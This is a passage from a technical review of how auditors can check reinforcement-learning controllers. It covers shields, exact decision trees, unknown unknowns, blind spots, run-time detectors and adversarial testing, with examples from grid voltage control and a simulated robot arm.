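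For a simulated three-lane highway on which the car can change speed, the shield's table has 232,216 entries, and a single tree for the whole shield has 555 nodes. The tree of categories has 57 nodes, and the second-level trees have 45 on average. The smaller trees help a driver who wants to understand one situation, but an auditor who wants to check the whole shield has to read all the second-level trees, which together may be larger than the single tree. The researchers measure readability only by the number of nodes and leave a user study to future work.

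A limit on the risk of each action doesn't limit the risk of a whole run. In one set of tests, the agent crosses slippery ice with holes in it, and the limit is 7.5%. The risk calculation for each action assumes that the agent will take the safest actions afterwards, but the shield doesn't force it to. Suppose the agent tries ten moves in a row that each carry a 5% chance of falling into a hole, and a risk-free action is available after each. The shield permits all ten moves, but together they carry a 40% chance of falling in. The highway tests avoid this problem by setting the limit to zero.

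### When the model is wrong

Except for TripleTree, all these methods for examining consequences need a model of the environment and a person to define what is unsafe or what counts as the goal.

| Method | Needed in addition to the policy | Effect of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Bewley and Lawry | recordings in order, with rewards | consequences are missing where recordings are missing |
| Schilling and colleagues | equations of motion, starting states, goal and unsafe states | the proof may not hold for the real system |
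| König and colleagues | a formula for the next state, starting states, unsafe or goal states | the proof may not hold, and retraining may target the wrong situations |
| Cascioli and colleagues | all possible outcomes of each action, a failure condition | a missing outcome can hide a fault |
| *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* | the probability of each outcome, a safety rule, a risk limit | the shield permits or blocks the wrong actions |

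If the thermostat's heater and cooler change the temperature by 3 degrees instead of 2, a room at 20.9 degrees warms to 23.9, although the analysis proved that it would stay below 23. The tree is exact and the proof is valid, but the proof assumes a 2-degree change. Similarly, if the agent on the ice slips twice as often as the model assumes, a move with a calculated risk of 5% has a true risk of about 10%. The shield still permits the move, and the tree that explains the shield contains the same error.

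One remedy is to model the effect of each action as a range instead of a single number. If each action can change the temperature by anything from 2 to 3 degrees, the computed set covers every temperature from 18 to 24, which includes the real behaviour. The grid voltage controller would need many such ranges, because its next ten voltages also depend on loads and sunshine that it doesn't observe. Wider ranges make a proof more likely to hold on the real grid. But they also enlarge the computed sets, so the analysis takes longer, raises more false alarms, and may fail to prove that a safe controller is safe.

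## What the audit can and cannot show about unknown unknowns

Logemann concludes in his thesis that an auditor can ensure a policy has not learned unknown unknown strategies. Whether this is true depends on what counts as an unknown unknown, and researchers use the term differently.

### Unknown to whom, and when

A policy's failure is an unknown unknown to a person at a given time if they don't know about it and have no specific question in mind whose answer would reveal it. If they have the question but not the answer, the failure is a known unknown. The question must be specific because anyone can ask what a policy does in every possible situation. Nobody can answer that general question without a complete description of the policy, and Logemann's claim depends on the idea that an exact tree makes it answerable.

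A failure can stop being an unknown unknown without any change to the policy. Suppose an engineer has never considered that a voltage sensor might get stuck, and a colleague mentions it. The failure is now a known unknown for the engineer, though it was never an unknown unknown for the colleague.

How often something happens is separate from whether anyone knows about it. Grid operators plan for storms that come once in 50 years, but a policy can make a mistake every day that nobody has noticed.

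An out-of-distribution input differs from the training data. A reading of 1.3 p.u. may be out of distribution even though an engineer expected it, and the policy may handle it well. A known risk of unknown size is different from both an out-of-distribution input and an unknown unknown. For example, engineers know that lightning can trip a line but may not know how often it will.

*Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) traces unknown situations to three causes: the environment changes after training, the agent explores too little of it, or the agent learns too little from what it encounters. The paper counts only the first as an unknown unknown and calls the other two known unknowns, because tests in the training environment could reveal them. But if nobody thinks to run those tests, an auditor can be just as unaware of these failures.

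Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, define the term relative to the learning agent instead. The agent has an aware domain, the set of states whose existence it has registered, and an unknown unknown is any state outside that set. The domain grows with every episode of training:

S_{t+1} = S_t ∪ {states visited in episode t + 1}.

A state stays in the domain once the agent has visited it. The agent initially gives a new state the average value of the states it already knows. Zhu and colleagues justify this with the homeland condition, their assumption that new states are probably worth no more than the average known state. Their definition, like the auditor's, depends on who is unaware and when. Unlike the auditor's, it doesn't require harm, and it concerns what the agent has encountered rather than what a person has thought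 of.

Suppose a voltage controller takes a harmful action at voltages it met thousands of times in training. Haider and colleagues would call this a known unknown, Zhu and colleagues would not count the state as unknown at all, and for an auditor who doesn't know about the behavior, it is an unknown unknown. The thesis is about strategies a policy has *learned*, so its claim best fits this kind of failure. The claim applies much less to changes in the environment, which are the only failures Haider and colleagues call unknown unknowns.

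### Six failures of a voltage controller

The table applies the claim to six ways a voltage controller could fail, assuming that the auditor has an exact tree and is an experienced grid engineer.

| Failure | Does the tree contain the evidence? | Does tracing from an output bring it up? | Would the expert recognise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surprising action on ordinary inputs | yes | yes, if the auditor asks about that action | probably, with a standard such as a droop curve |
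| A harmful region too small to catch the eye | yes, with exact borders | yes, if the auditor asks about that action | yes, if they look at it |
| An input outside the declared limits | no | no | only that the limits are too narrow |
| A stuck sensor that reports plausible values | only the response to the false reading | no | only if they think of sensor faults |
| A line outage that no input records | no | no | only that line status is missing from the inputs |
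| A harmful interaction with another controller | only one controller's part in it | no | no, if they have no concept of it |

A surprising action is the easiest case to notice, but the expert may still overlook it. Logemann and Veith, for instance, don't discuss the sign of their controller's nearly constant 0.74 MVar setpoint. *Learning new attack vectors from misuse cases with deep reinforcement learning* (2023), an earlier paper from the same research group, gives an example in which positive values mean generating reactive power and negative values mean consuming it. If the controller follows that convention, it raises voltages that are already high.

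Tracing is better than testing at finding small regions. Suppose the controller injects up to 0.6 MVar when the voltage at bus 11 is between 1.0510 and 1.0515 p.u., and nothing on either side of that band. Random tests would probably miss the band, but a linear program finds it as easily as a large one. A person could still overlook it afterwards, for instance because Logemann and Veith's neighbourhood graph draws small regions as small points.

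A band like this also produces large coefficients in the formulas. The output of a ReLU network is continuous, so rising to 0.6 MVar and falling back to zero within 0.0005 p.u. requires a slope of at least 2,400 MVar per p.u. An auditor can therefore sort the leaves by the size of their coefficients and examine the steepest. This doesn't work for policies that choose from a list of actions, because their output can change abruptly at any border.

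The conversion ignores inputs outside the limits, such as those beyond the simulated data in Logemann and Veith's grid experiment. But the auditor can see the limits and ask for a new tree with wider ones.

The stuck sensor is harder to notice because nothing in the observation looks unusual. Suppose the owner repairs leaf C of the invented tree, so that the controller absorbs 0.6 MVar when bus 5 is above 0.98 p.u. and bus 11 is above 1.05 p.u. The sensor at bus 11 then sticks at 1.00 while the true voltage rises to 1.08. The controller follows leaf B and does nothing, which is the right action for the voltages it receives. The tree gives an auditor no reason to consider this fault. An auditor who thinks of it anyway can study it with the tree by fixing the reading at 1.00 and checking which leaves can still be reached. Leaf C can no longer be reached, so the controller has lost its only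 response to high voltage.

A line outage can also leave the observation looking normal. Suppose a line trips and bus 11 now gets its power by another route. The ten voltages may match those of an ordinary day, so the policy takes its usual action, but an injection at bus 5 no longer supports bus 11.

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) studies this kind of failure. In its example, a car trained in a simulator without ambulances keeps driving when it should pull over. The paper calls an observation a blind spot if the policy's action is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that produce that observation. The action may be right in all the others, so acceptable cases cannot prove the observation safe, however many there are. An expert's approval of a leaf has the same limit, because it covers only the grid conditions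 the expert has in mind.

Two controllers can destabilize a voltage together even if each works well alone. Suppose each one measures how far the voltage is from its target and moves it in the opposite direction by 1.2 times that amount. One controller alone turns a deviation of +0.01 p.u. into −0.002, then +0.0004, and the voltage soon settles. If two controllers react to the same deviation at once, they move the voltage by 2.4 times the deviation. The deviation goes from +0.01 to −0.014 to +0.0196, and after five steps it is about −0.054 p.u. The first controller's tree is identical in both cases, so an expert who didn't know that controllers can work against each other would approve it.

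The tree therefore contains all the evidence for only two of the six cases, the surprising action and the small region. In the last three, the policy may not have learned anything wrong, since the trouble comes from a sensor, the grid or another device. A grid operator has to worry about all six cases, although Logemann's thesis makes no claim about the last three.

### Choosing what to ask

Even when the tree contains the evidence, tracing finds a harmful action only if the auditor chooses to trace that output. Tracing returns the observations that produce the chosen outputs, so an auditor who asks about injections above 0.5 MVar will find every harmful injection above 0.5 MVar and no other harm.

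No list of outputs corresponds to "harmful", because the same output can be harmful in one situation and correct in another. Leaf B of the invented tree, for example, wrongly outputs a setpoint of zero when bus 11 needs support. An auditor who traces that setpoint back to its inputs gets all of leaf B, which also contains every quiet day on the grid. The faulty cases are included, but nothing distinguishes them from the thousands in which a setpoint of zero is correct.

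In *Combining AI control systems and human decision support via robustness and criticality*, Woods, Grushin and colleagues (2024) describe the same limit in tools that answer questions about data: the user "can only explore questions that they know to ask". Such tools help with known unknowns. Tracing from a chosen output is one such tool, although its answers are complete.

An auditor can avoid part of the problem by starting from a situation instead of an action. For example, asking what the policy does whenever any bus is below 0.90 p.u. reveals the fault in leaf B. But the auditor has to think of that situation first.

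An auditor who compares the policy with a reference such as a droop curve doesn't have to choose an output to trace. For each leaf and each of the curve's five straight pieces, one linear program can check whether the policy's setpoint is too high and another whether it is too low. A tree with 1,000 leaves therefore takes at most 10,000 linear programs.

Comparing the policy with a reference controller can uncover harm that nobody imagined, but only where the two act differently. Suppose the reference is a droop controller at bus 5, which does nothing while the voltage there is between 0.98 and 1.02 p.u. With bus 5 at 1.00, the comparison finds the harmful injection in leaf C, because the droop controller would not inject there. It misses the fault in leaf B, because the droop controller, like the policy, can't detect the low voltage at bus 11 and does nothing. The comparison will also list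 many harmless differences, since the owner presumably trained the policy to do better than a droop controller.

### Reading every region

An auditor could instead go through all the regions, whatever their outputs. The auditor then doesn't have to choose a question, and only this version of the audit could support Logemann's conclusion. It is clearly worth doing for a tree with a few dozen simple leaves.

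The time required rises quickly with the size of the tree, to an estimated 1,500 hours or more for 280,000 leaves. Logemann and Veith acknowledge that when there are many inputs and outputs, it is considerably harder to read a strategy directly from the tree, and therefore to give guarantees.

*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* likewise presents its trees as explanations only after simplifying them with measures of each input's importance. Like a saliency map, such a measure would not show a harmful band between 1.0510 and 1.0515 p.u., so the simplification leaves out the kind of detail the audit needs.

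Even a patient reader can miss harmful leaves and suspect harmless ones. Suppose a reader has a 90% chance of noticing each harmful leaf. If the tree has 20 of them, the chance of noticing them all is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If the same reader wrongly suspects one harmless leaf in 100, a tree with 280,000 leaves produces about 2,800 false alarms, and somebody has to investigate each one. How often experts notice a harmful leaf has to be measured.

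### Do people find faults they were not told about?

The most direct evidence comes from image classifiers, not policies. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to rely on irrelevant cues. They added a hospital's tag to the X-rays of all the youngest patients in one data set, so that the classifier learned to estimate a patient's age from the tag. Other classifiers relied on a striped pattern or a blurred background.

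They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to judge classifiers of dog breeds. Some participants received a warning about possible irrelevant cues. Each participant saw one of three kinds of explanation or none. SmoothGrad highlights the pixels that influence a decision, TCAV measures how much a classifier relies on a concept that the user specifies, and the third method shows the most influential training images. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

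| Explanation | Faulty classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, warning | Sound classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the faulty classifier. SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered its rating by a point compared with the sound one, so the explanations were of some use. But a median of 3 would not stop anyone from deploying it. Only people who had both TCAV and a warning tended to reject it. In separate measurements, Adebayo and colleagues found that the pixel-based methods often highlighted an irrelevant cue even when the classifier did not rely on it.

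Auditors may do better with trees than these results suggest. If the hospital tag were an input variable, an exact tree would test for it explicitly, and that test would be much easier to notice than a bright patch on an X-ray. But the participants only had to judge a dog-breed classifier, while an auditor may have to find one bad leaf among thousands.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown irrelevant cues, and introduces a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation detect them. Whether explanations can reveal such cues should therefore not be treated as settled. But a person can miss a fault even when an explanation contains enough information to detect it.

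Research on blind spots in reinforcement learning has mostly tested whether software can learn to find them from an expert's feedback. Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested this on two simple games. In one, the agent had learned to catch falling fruit and then encountered harmful fruit that it couldn't distinguish from the rest. A simulated expert gave feedback, and a program learned to predict where the agent would make serious mistakes.

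The results depended heavily on how the feedback was collected. The researchers scored the predictions from 0 to 1, penalizing both missed blind spots and false alarms. With an expert who objected only to serious mistakes, feedback on random situations gave a score of 0.70 on situations the program had not seen. When the expert watched the agent play and corrected it, the score was 0.52. When the expert demonstrated good play and then reviewed the agent's differing choices, it was only 0.15. A good player stays away from harmful fruit, so the demonstrations contained no situations close to it, which is where the agent made its worst mistakes.

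In the other game, a version of Flappy Bird, an agent scored −316 when it never asked for help. With predictions learned from corrections, it asked 14% of the time and scored −125. With predictions learned from reviewed demonstrations, it asked only 5% of the time and scored −373, worse than never asking. An auditor who checks a controller only in situations from a well-run grid could gain false confidence in the same way.

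*A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021) infers blind spots from patterns of mistakes. In one experiment, people memorised a menu and cooked several dishes using salt and sugar that the researchers had made indistinguishable. The participants also made other mistakes, such as forgetting ingredients, but the method could infer which errors came from confusing the two. Because it relies on mistakes, it can't find a fault that hasn't caused any yet.

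None of these studies tested decision trees, and newer work doesn't supply the missing evidence. Zhu and colleagues prove how quickly an agent can learn in states it didn't know about, and Woods and colleagues walk through a few examples from a video game. The evidence gives no reason to assume that experts reliably notice faults they haven't been warned about, but it can't show how often they would notice one in a decision tree.

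### Detectors, attackers and a second expert

Some failures become visible only while the policy is running. A detector compares the current situation with the training data and hands control to a simple fallback if the difference is too large. Haider and colleagues tested three detectors on a simulated robot arm that moves a box to a target. The policy succeeded in 99 of 100 normal runs. The researchers then changed the box or its position in five ways and ran the policy 100 times with each change. They counted a run as dangerous if the box fell to the floor or dropped more than ten centimetres onto the table.

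The KNN detector compares single observations with the training data. The LSTM detector predicts the next few observations from earlier ones, and PEDM predicts the next observation from the current one and the robot's action. The table shows how many dangerous runs the fallback (stopping the robot) could have prevented, and how often each detector raised the alarm in time.

| Change | Dangerous runs | Preventable | KNN in time | LSTM in time | PEDM in time |
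|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger box | 52 | 51 | 83% | 94% | 98% |
| Heavier box | 30 | 30 | 10% | 13% | 43% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 58% | 69% | 81% |
| Box near the edge of the table | 12 | 11 | 92% | 67% | 75% |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 18% | 32% | 29% |

All three detectors scored about 0.9 on a common measure of how well they told changed environments from normal ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But averaged over the five changes, they gave a timely alarm for only 52% to 65% of the dangerous events. Their false-alarm rates were 81% to 85% because they reacted to many harmless changes. Even a perfect detector would not have helped in 47 of the 198 dangerous runs, because stopping the robot could no longer prevent the fall.

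Haider and colleagues recommend that, before choosing a detector, one work out how unknown events could show up in the task. The heavier box resembles the line outage, because the robot's observations don't include weight. Only the detector that used the robot's actions to predict what would happen next caught a substantial share of these cases. A detector for line outages would similarly have to predict how the voltages respond to each setpoint. The box near the edge resembles an input outside the declared limits, and the simple comparison of observations worked best for that case.

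The experiment also illustrates how hard it is to test for unknown unknowns. Haider and colleagues admit that, strictly speaking, each of the five changes became a known unknown once they defined it. The results show how the detectors handle changes missing from their training data, but only changes the researchers had thought of.

Woods and colleagues suggest a different way to direct human attention while a system runs. They estimate how many mistakes the agent could make at each moment before losing a significant amount of reward, and call in a person when this number is low. They report that in the game Beamrider, reviewing the 5% of moments with the least room for error could prevent 47% of losses. This lets a person examine situations they had not anticipated. But, like VIPER's weights, the method does not account for any harm the reward leaves out.

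Adversarial search looks for failures before deployment. *Learning new attack vectors from misuse cases with deep reinforcement learning* starts from experts' descriptions of known attacks on power grids and trains an attacking agent to find variations or entirely new attacks in a simulation. According to the paper, most earlier studies only trained agents to carry out a known attack. The researchers have to specify the harm, for example by rewarding the agent for pushing voltages out of their permitted band, but the agent can find ways to cause it that they did not expect. Logemann and Veith report that their group's attackers caused voltage violations by exploiting a weakness in how the grid used its voltage regulators. Finding no attack proves little, because the agent may not have searched well enough or the simulation may lack the relevant device.

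A second expert can contribute a concept that the first one lacks. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) models this with a software agent whose model initially lacks some of the relevant variables. When an expert's advice mentions one of them, the agent adds it to its model. In the experiments, the agent learned the best policy for a problem with about a million states. People may respond to advice differently, but the result supports choosing a second reader who knows things the first does not, since two engineers from the same control room are likely to overlook the same things.

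| Failure | Detector at run time | Adversarial search | Second expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising action on ordinary inputs | nothing, because the inputs look normal | can find it if it leads to the specified harm | may apply a different standard |
| Very small harmful region | usually nothing | may find it, if the attacker can steer the grid there | another chance to notice it |
| Input outside the limits | a simple range check catches it | can find it if the simulation goes beyond the limits | may know that such values occur |
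| Stuck sensor | may notice readings that don't fit its predictions | can find it if the attacker can falsify readings | a sensor technician would probably ask about it |
| Unrecorded line outage | may notice that voltages respond differently | can find it if the simulation includes outages | a grid planner would probably ask about it |
| Interaction with another controller | may raise an alarm once the voltages start to swing | can find it if the simulation includes both controllers | the other controller's engineer may recognise it |

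The exact tree remains the best tool for the very small region, because it gives the region's borders even if no simulation reaches it. For the unrecorded outage and the interaction, the auditor needs information about the grid that no conversion of the policy can provide.
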